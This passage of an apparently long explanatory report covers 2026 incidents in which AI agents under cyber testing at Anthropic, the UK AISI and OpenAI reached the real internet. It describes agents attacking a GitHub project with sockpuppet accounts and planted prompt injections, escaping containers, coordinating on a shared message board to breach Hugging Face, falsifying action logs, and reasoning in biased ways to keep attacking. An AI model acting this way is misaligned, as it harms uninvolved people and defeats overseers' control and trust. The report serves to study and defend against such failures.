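Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included non-cyber tests, training records and all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

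This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out milder incidents. It also depends on Claude's judgement of other Claude transcripts. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. The search did find the four known incidents again, which shows that it could detect cases like those but is weaker evidence that it could detect cases that look different.

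The victims had not raised the alarm either. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations in the first set of incidents on 27 July, it could reach only two, and neither had detected the activity. By September it had notified everyone affected. Testers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a test stayed inside its sandbox. The only outside defence known to have reacted was PyPI's, which removed a malicious package without anyone needing to know it came from an AI test.

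Anthropic later changed its view of the cause after analysing the incident transcripts more closely. In July it had mainly blamed the misconfiguration, largely because the agents kept describing their surroundings as simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. It now thinks the agents read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. These explanations can both be true, because the open connection let the agents reach real systems and their own behaviour led them to attack those systems.

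### One partner and several developers

On 7 August 2026, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity testing with Irregular. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, identifies the Meta model as Muse Spark and lists its case among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

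The developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Irregular responded that it was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues". The first statement agrees with Anthropic's account, in which the agents used an open path and basic techniques. But the agents could still have harmed the organisations they broke into, since even a simple attack can delete someone's account. The second statement covers only the present, not how long the connections had been open.

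When several developers use the same partner, a single mistake can expose all of them. Outside partners can still offer a wider range of environments than a developer could build alone, and an independent check on its models. But the developer and the partner may each assume that the other has tested the isolation. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, which is a sensible way to avoid that problem. The changes it announced in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, include monitors that halt a run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

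METR has agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets it interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this investigation is separate from METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, which is about how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

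Until METR reports, the detailed account of what the agents did comes from the company that was testing them. Outsiders can check part of that account because Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run.

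## What happened when test agents were given internet access on purpose?

AISI deliberately gave its test agents open internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time, whereas the internet connection in Anthropic's tests was an accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents took action against real people and organisations. They did this with the access AISI had granted, without escaping from their sandboxes.

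### The test and the count

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, and later identified 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test. They came from 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
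| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other five models never went out of scope, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that they never would.

The 19 actions also differ a lot in seriousness. AISI described all 10 runs in its blog post as targeting real people and organisations, but wrote more cautiously in its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, that the 19 actions included such cases.

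The GPT-5.6 Sol run shows why the more cautious wording is better. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent registered accounts with six internet service providers, some of which offer tunnelling, which makes a program on a private machine reachable from outside. It got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and put its attack tools on the public internet. But it aimed them at a machine inside the range, and the attack failed. Four Mythos 5 runs exposed attack tools in the same way. Misusing real companies' services, as these agents did, is much less serious than trying to deceive a stranger.

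### The attack on an open-source project

The worst case involved a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. If they accept malicious code, the result is a supply-chain attack like the one on PyPI.

A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for keywords related to its exercise and found a project it wrongly connected with its target. According to iTnews, chance matches in keywords and network names led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malware. It used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's sign-up checks.

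The agent then put pressure on the two maintainers who could approve the change. It researched them and emailed both under invented names. It also sent files, some of them harmful, through an online transfer service to persuade people or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Using a second GitHub account, it posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change.

The agent also targeted other AI systems. It hid instructions in a public bug report, where a coding assistant might read and follow them. It also left a fake automated message for the next AI agent, claiming that the change had been approved. The agent was itself carrying out prompt injection, an attack that people usually discuss with agents as the victims.

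Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent publicly denied it. According to the summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting support from its second account so that the two comments wouldn't look coordinated. It also replaced the malware with another version while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake, and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI's timeline of the incident covers about 34.5 hours.

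The agent doesn't seem to have needed secret information for any of these steps. It worked from public pages and used accounts it had created for invented people.

### Agents that found each other's accounts

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the same test could use it. It later added instructions on how to coordinate. AISI found that later agents had discovered and used the accounts and materials left for them.

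The agents could reach GitHub from their virtual machines and leave things there for one another. Something similar may have happened in the Opus 4.7 incident, where an agent found accounts that other AI instances had probably created. In AISI's test, the agent left the accounts on purpose.

If a later agent goes out of scope partly because an earlier one left it an account and instructions, the two runs aren't independent evidence of how often a model misbehaves. AISI cautioned that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, and that most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

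### Why did the agents go out of scope?

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to solve the cyber range and deception looked like a way to do it. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. AISI also names several contributing conditions, but its evidence suggests that none is sufficient by itself.

The task was hard, and in a number of runs an error in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. This fits with Anthropic's incidents, where agents often looked elsewhere after losing their target or failing against it. But in some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

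Open internet access made the attacks possible, but it can't fully explain them either, because agents stayed in scope in 112 of the 122 runs. The same is true of the missing cyber classifiers, which Out-Law, a legal news service, lists among the technical report's five possible factors. The model also mattered. Kumari reports that when Anthropic later replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

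AISI also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute had not been sure that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested what effect a warning might have had. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model would continue from. A simulator with no internet access then produced the results of the model's actions.

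The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section prohibiting the attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition therefore seems to work much better than information about who might get hurt, but it isn't completely reliable. Testers would normally put such a rule in the task's instructions, where it might work better than it did in the summary.

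The last condition, the lack of monitoring designed for the test, explains why the attack lasted so long but not why it began. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Anthropic's January incident, by contrast, took about seven months to come to light. But the attempts to deceive people had not set off any alarm, so the attack might have continued for longer if the agent had used an ordinary connection instead of Tor.

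### What did the agent believe?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the same uncertainty and Anthropic's plan to investigate the incident itself. AISI and Anthropic both published follow-up analyses on 23 October.

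The agent's reasoning was inconsistent. At one point it thought it more likely that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it apparently concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise. Recognising that a website is real doesn't settle whether the people on it are real, since a test designer could create GitHub accounts for fictional people.

But the agent had poor grounds for thinking this had happened. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. When the researchers asked several models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found was for the maintainer being simulated. Mythos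 5 made such arguments more often than any other model tested.

If these had been honest mistakes, we would expect at least some of them to favor stopping. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions seem to depend on what would let it continue with the task. They also found that Mythos 5 often kept attacking in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm a real person. So a false belief that everyone was simulated can't be the whole explanation.

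These findings rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not accurately reflect what drives its behaviour. The researchers also had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so they have only indirect evidence for their suggestion that its training favoured completing tasks. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

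AISI also cautions that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It is checking its past tests for comparable behaviour and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts by the time of the iTnews report.

### What limited the harm?

People who were careful about unfamiliar code did the most to limit the harm. The maintainer refused to approve the pull request, despite the agent's fake reviewer. AISI also reports that an outsider who doubted the code tested it in a sandbox. According to the technical report, the agent briefly had access to that sandbox, so the malware ran on someone else's system, but in an environment built to contain it.

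AISI found no evidence that the agent caused real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had interacted with. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and failed because people were vigilant. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. A busy maintainer might have accepted a plausible bug fix that a second person seemed to have checked.

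AISI's finding of no harm is reasonable if harm means things like infected computers or stolen data. But the maintainer and the people who examined the code had to deal with an attack from the institute's test without having agreed to take part. That burden was small compared with the harm of a successful attack, but it fell entirely on outsiders.

### Should test agents have the open internet?

AISI argues for open internet access because capable human attackers have it, and tests without it may underestimate what such an attacker could do with a model. The agents also needed to download tools for their task. AISI noted that its configuration was common practice in tests of advanced models, although AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

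Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". The cyber classifiers were also switched off, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who takes a similar view: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible.

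Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI systems, attributes more of the problem to the models. In the same article, he points out that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. He thinks this may be hard to fix, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

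Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree about what deserves the most attention, but both views support restricting an agent's access. If the attacks were predictable, AISI should have prevented them, and if developers can't yet train this behaviour away, testers can't rely on the model to stay in scope.

Realism is a good reason to let an agent download tools and read public documentation, as an attacker would, but a much worse reason to let it contact strangers. A real attacker might get into a company by deceiving one of its software suppliers. A fictional company has no real suppliers, so an agent that looks for them on the real internet can only find people who have nothing to do with the exercise. Even if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it almost certainly wouldn't have brought the agent closer to the flag, so the test would have revealed little about whether such an attack works.

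Open internet access revealed an important behaviour that AISI hadn't expected, a model deceiving real people without being prompted to. AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. A sealed range might not have shown it, though AISI has since observed similar attacks in fully simulated tests, now that it knows what to look for.

AISI has largely accepted the case for restrictions. Its cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard, and staff must now justify granting it. In its October post on the follow-up study, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

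## What are the risks of running untrusted code and tools in a test environment that resembles production?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. AISI had given its agents open internet access, and Anthropic's agents had a connection that nobody knew about, but OpenAI had blocked direct internet access. Its agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them a service that supplied packages, and they used it to reach the internet.

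Anyone who tests hacking skills has to run untrusted code, meaning code whose behaviour they haven't verified. They can limit what the code can reach, but an environment that resembles production tends to give it access to more.

### Where untrusted code comes from

The agent writes much of the code itself, including scripts that probe the target and programs that attack it. This code runs inside the sandbox, so it first endangers the host machine and then whatever that machine can reach on the tester's network. It can also make the test score wrong. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, give the example of an agent that writes a program to check a target for flaws. The program crashes because of its own bug, the agent attributes the crash to the target, and a scorer that only looks for a crash awards the point. An agent might also accidentally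 fix a flaw in the target and then fail to find it.

The agent also installs packages and tools written by strangers. A malicious package would run with the agent's permissions, and it could affect other runs too, because a package service often stores one copy of each download and sends it to everyone who requests it. OpenAI found that one of its agents had replaced the stored copy of a test target with its own version, so that its assigned target would load this version and the agent could take control of the target. OpenAI found no evidence that any run had loaded the replacement, but every run that used the service could have received it.

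Downloads can also inflate the score, since an agent that finds a published solution will look more skilled than it is. If an agent can publish packages as well as install them, it can harm outsiders, like those whose systems ran the malicious package from PyPI.

Outside suppliers also provide tasks, targets and scoring programs. Testers may trust this material because it comes from a partner or a well-known benchmark, but a wrong network setting in it can expose outsiders, as it did in Anthropic's tests. A weak scoring program mainly makes the score less valid. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could cheat on every task in some benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a popular test of programming. A task with no solution can be more dangerous than a weak scoring program, because an agent that can't succeed as intended may attack its surroundings.

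### What resemblance to production adds

Programmers install packages, look things up online and log in to shared services. An agent that can do none of this will fail at many tasks that a real programmer or attacker could complete, so testers reproduce this access in the test environment.

A package service needs internet access to fetch new packages. An agent that can make the service fetch something else has outbound access in practice, even if the agent's own sandbox has none.

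If every test run logs in to a service with the same credential, the tester doesn't have to issue and cancel thousands of separate logins. But every run then has the same permissions on the service, and a file that one agent leaves there may be visible to all the others.

Familiar names in realistic tasks can also lead an agent to real organisations, as happened in the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face probably hosted material for their tasks, which made it an obvious place to look for help.

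Some runs need a live connection, and the environment that serves them may also serve other runs. OpenAI had a web cache that gave some of its runs controlled access to internet content. Even when the targets in a test are fictional, the test runs on real machines. OpenAI's sandboxes ran on its research infrastructure, which had its own cloud accounts, passwords and keys.

A test environment that has production's connections but not its safeguards is in some respects more dangerous than production. OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber classifiers or the standing instructions that tell its coding agents to stay within bounds. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task, both in the usual test set-up and in the one customers use. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the customers' set-up. OpenAI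 has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests, but a difference that large suggests that the missing instructions mattered.

### One package service for thousands of agents

OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container, with tools such as a shell and a browser. OpenAI managed the network rules that determined what each run could reach separately from the containers. The agents were not supposed to contact public package indexes directly. They used Artifactory, a commercial package service made by JFrog, which OpenAI hosted itself. Many runs shared one Artifactory credential.

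This design is sensible if the main worry is careless or unauthorised browsing. The agents get their packages, and the tester controls one path to the internet instead of thousands. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. But the separate containers did not keep the agents apart if they could all write to the same service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating or keep their activity separate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

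### Impossible tasks and the first messages

The problems began in training, which used the same environment as testing. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the files through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

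Four days later, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential already let the agents write to the service, so they did not have to break into anything.

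By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access. Nobody closed the route for good, and agents were still using Artifactory to contact outside services in June. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response.

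Broken tasks can also do harm long after the run in which they appear, because they affect what models learn. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time itself. It received a reward for this, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had trained that model to be highly persistent.

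### An alert, an outage and a restart

In a test called ExploitGym, agents receive software with a vulnerability and must build a working attack on it. On 26 June, agents taking the test used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential, which carried few permissions, into one with full administrator control of Artifactory.

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was a serious misjudgement, though it may have been an easy one to make, because scanning that would suggest an intruder on an office network can look like part of an agent's task during a hacking test.

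Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July because of the agents' heavy use. The outage finally prompted a thorough investigation, and on 5 July responders found signs that someone had taken over the service, including an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline and built a new one. They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the message board was.

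Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new service came online. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about but kept the basic design. One complicated program was still connected to both the agents and the internet, so the agents only had to find another flaw in it.

JFrog later fixed the weaknesses. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, according to JFrog's release notes, attackers could combine several of them into a critical attack if the service allowed anonymous access. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it in production. So the risk came partly from unknown flaws and partly from how customers might configure the product.

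### The attack on Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym tests involved tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the main message board on the rebuilt service. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, around 1,200 had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and took control of the host virtual machine. When it tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's normal outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent went through Artifactory instead.

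On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset, and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, whose servers process uploaded datasets automatically. By the afternoon, the agents could run their own commands on those servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that platforms like it are especially exposed during this processing, because they have to process other people's data.

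So Hugging Face was also running untrusted code on machines that held credentials for other parts of its network. The security vendor that Mythos 5 broke into had made a similar mistake with its package scanner. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed credentials. The recommended defences are old, such as isolating whatever executes code and using credentials that expire quickly and carry few permissions.

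The agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers) in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed a modification to its code, but this never reached Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets that its users download. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

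The attack also affected other organisations. The agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, according to The Hacker News. They also took over a server that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had set up to run another hacking benchmark. The server didn't require a login, so the agents could use it as a base for their attack on a third organisation.

On 19 July, agents powered by a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. On the same day, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys for its systems. OpenAI says that no customer data was affected. But this shows that using only fictional data in a test offers little protection if the systems that run the test hold real credentials.

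An alert about this activity on OpenAI's own systems led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 16 July, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files.

### Three accounts of the same attack

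Hugging Face, OpenAI and the METR team each investigated the attack, but they had different evidence and did not fully agree about the agents' motive.

| Investigator | Main evidence | Main period covered | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and records recovered from a server the agents used | 9–13 July | To steal the test's solutions |
| OpenAI | Its system logs, the agents' reasoning and training records | May–July | To cheat by finding solutions |
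| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | 7–13 July | To learn how the scorer worked |

According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 of the agents' actions, which is good evidence of what happened to its systems. An outsider would also naturally think the agents were trying to steal the answers, since they were looking for files related to their tests.

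Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which makes their explanation of the motive more convincing. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal the flags. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records on Hugging Face would show how this check worked.

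OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the flags that the agents had already generated would have earned them the points. About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company to learn how to get past this nonexistent check. Many realised that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The METR team's account has limitations. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the records of their actions. The cases the team found were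 small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

The evidence points to impossible tasks as an important cause. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break with the intended vulnerability. The 22% and 30–40% figures measure different things, since an agent may be able to capture a flag without using the intended vulnerability.

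The message board also made the agents more dangerous than they would have been alone. Some were willing to run a risky experiment for the others even if it ruined their own chances on a task. If agents can find each other, testers who judge the risk by what one isolated agent can do will underestimate it.

### How much stronger is a virtual machine?

Containers share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can give an agent control of the whole machine and every container on it. An agent in a virtual machine would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to take over the host.

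OpenAI's agents showed that container escapes are a practical danger. Besides the escape on 9 July, agents got into Artifactory's container on 19 July, used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over the host machine, and then moved on to other systems. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, tests how well AI models can break out of containers.

Containers remain popular because they start quickly and use little memory, which matters to a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Lightweight virtual machines come closer to containers in startup time and memory use, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that they vary in how much they expose.

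Even a perfect virtual machine protects only the host. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving notes on Artifactory or using it to reach the internet, because they could do both from inside their sandboxes. In response, OpenAI required virtual machines for this kind of work and removed Artifactory from the environment.

### The incident in September

On 20 September, after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its environment, another agent in training reached the internet. It had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web, but its search tool kept returning irrelevant results. The agent tried other ways to search, then tested its network connection and eventually found a gap in the restrictions, through which it sent questions to a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that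 it sent at least 20 questions, including one about the capital of France.

The direct harm seems to have been small, but the incident undermined OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the safety case relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

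The first assumption was false. The second seems to have held, because the monitoring system raised an alert and a person acknowledged it within three minutes. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it ought to have been stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert, but the attack on Hugging Face shows how much agents can do in a few hours.

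OpenAI also said that the training process had already been penalising this behaviour correctly. The penalty evidently hadn't eliminated the behaviour by then, so OpenAI still needed working network restrictions. It paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

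### Does a test have to be more secure than its target?

Abdelnabi and colleagues had argued in May, before these incidents became public, that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses will look for the easiest way to score. If the target is a carefully checked encryption library and the test runs on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out of the sandbox and reading the answers may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. The score then reflects the weakness of the environment rather than the agent's ability to attack the target.

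The researchers distinguish between inner protections, which come from the model's training to behave well, and outer protections, which are built into the environment. Most benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. The researchers consider this a mistake in security testing, because a model that gets better at hacking gets better at both solving the task and cheating on it.

The article illustrates its argument with an invented benchmark and reports no experiment, but the OpenAI case fits the argument well. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product while failing to break their assigned targets. The case also shows a problem with the rule. If a target is impossible to break, no environment can be more secure than the target, and any weakness elsewhere will be easier to exploit. Testers therefore need to check that their tasks can be solved, as well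 as strengthen their sandboxes.

The rule is also hard to apply because nobody can measure exactly how secure a system is. As a rough guide, the researchers suggest having agents attack the environment and treating it as secure enough if the agents haven't succeeded after spending, say, $10,000. The researchers admit that passing this test guarantees nothing. The test would also underestimate the danger if thousands of agents later shared their discoveries, as they did at OpenAI, because together they could spend far more than the test's budget.

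Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September incident gives this view some support, though it involved a specific gap that OpenAI could close.

The rule also has to cover systems the tester doesn't own. When OpenAI's agents couldn't break their targets, they broke into Hugging Face. A tester can strengthen its own package service but can't make other companies' systems harder to attack than the target, so its only option is to keep the agents from reaching them.

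## Do agents act differently when they believe their surroundings are simulated?

An agent in a hacking test often can't tell a real target from a fictional one, because cyber ranges imitate real companies and services. Anthropic noted in July that a target that looks real is therefore not clear evidence that the agent has left the simulation. If an agent attacks a real company while writing in its reasoning that the company is fake, it is hard to tell whether it made an honest mistake or settled on the explanation that let it continue the attack.

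### From an honest mistake to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic thought the agents had mostly made an honest mistake, and called their belief that everything was simulated "arguably" reasonable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, summarised the argument as a defence of Claude's behaviour: Claude believed it was in a simulation, so it was doing what its user intended.

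Some facts in the July account already did not fit this defence well. Mythos 5 dismissed its early doubts partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates. It also treated the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway.

In September, after running experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic described two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. For example, in a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical.

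The revision didn't attribute any hidden goals to the models. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises throughout and never tried to conceal what they did.

### Rerunning a recorded attack

The most informative of Anthropic's experiments used resampling, the method that AISI applied to the GitHub attack. Researchers edit a transcript just before an important action and let the model continue from there many times. If the model attacks about as often with the edit as without it, the edit probably made little difference. When a replay runs for several turns, another Claude model makes up the tool outputs.

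The researchers also interrupted the transcripts to ask the agent questions, such as whether its actions might affect real people. As in AISI's study, the answers aren't fully reliable. They varied with the wording of the questions, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The evidence comes from only three incidents, since Anthropic hasn't yet studied the January incident in the same depth. A replay starts when the model is already on a particular path, so some of the bad behaviour may just be the model continuing along it. The made-up tool outputs are imperfect, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than any single rate.

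### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet when it saw them out of context. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the PyPI run without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% came from a real system rather than a simulated one. During the run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed the outputs to the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether they were real the other 27%.

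This gap probably overstates the bias. The copies hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access and so gave the agent a good reason to expect a simulation. The researchers also asked the copies directly about something the agent had never had to consider. But a careful agent would have come to doubt the prompt as evidence of the real internet accumulated, whereas Mythos 5 became more confident.

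Shortly after the model committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. The rate had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose again to about 30% near the end, after software condensed the transcript to make room for more text. An earlier condensation had lowered the rate, so the model's stated confidence seems to have depended partly on how its history was summarised.

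Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers told it that no operator would read the answer, in 27% of answers compared with 13% normally. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them one tool's output described the environment as real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's output can include made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive by itself.

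### What made Mythos 5 stop?

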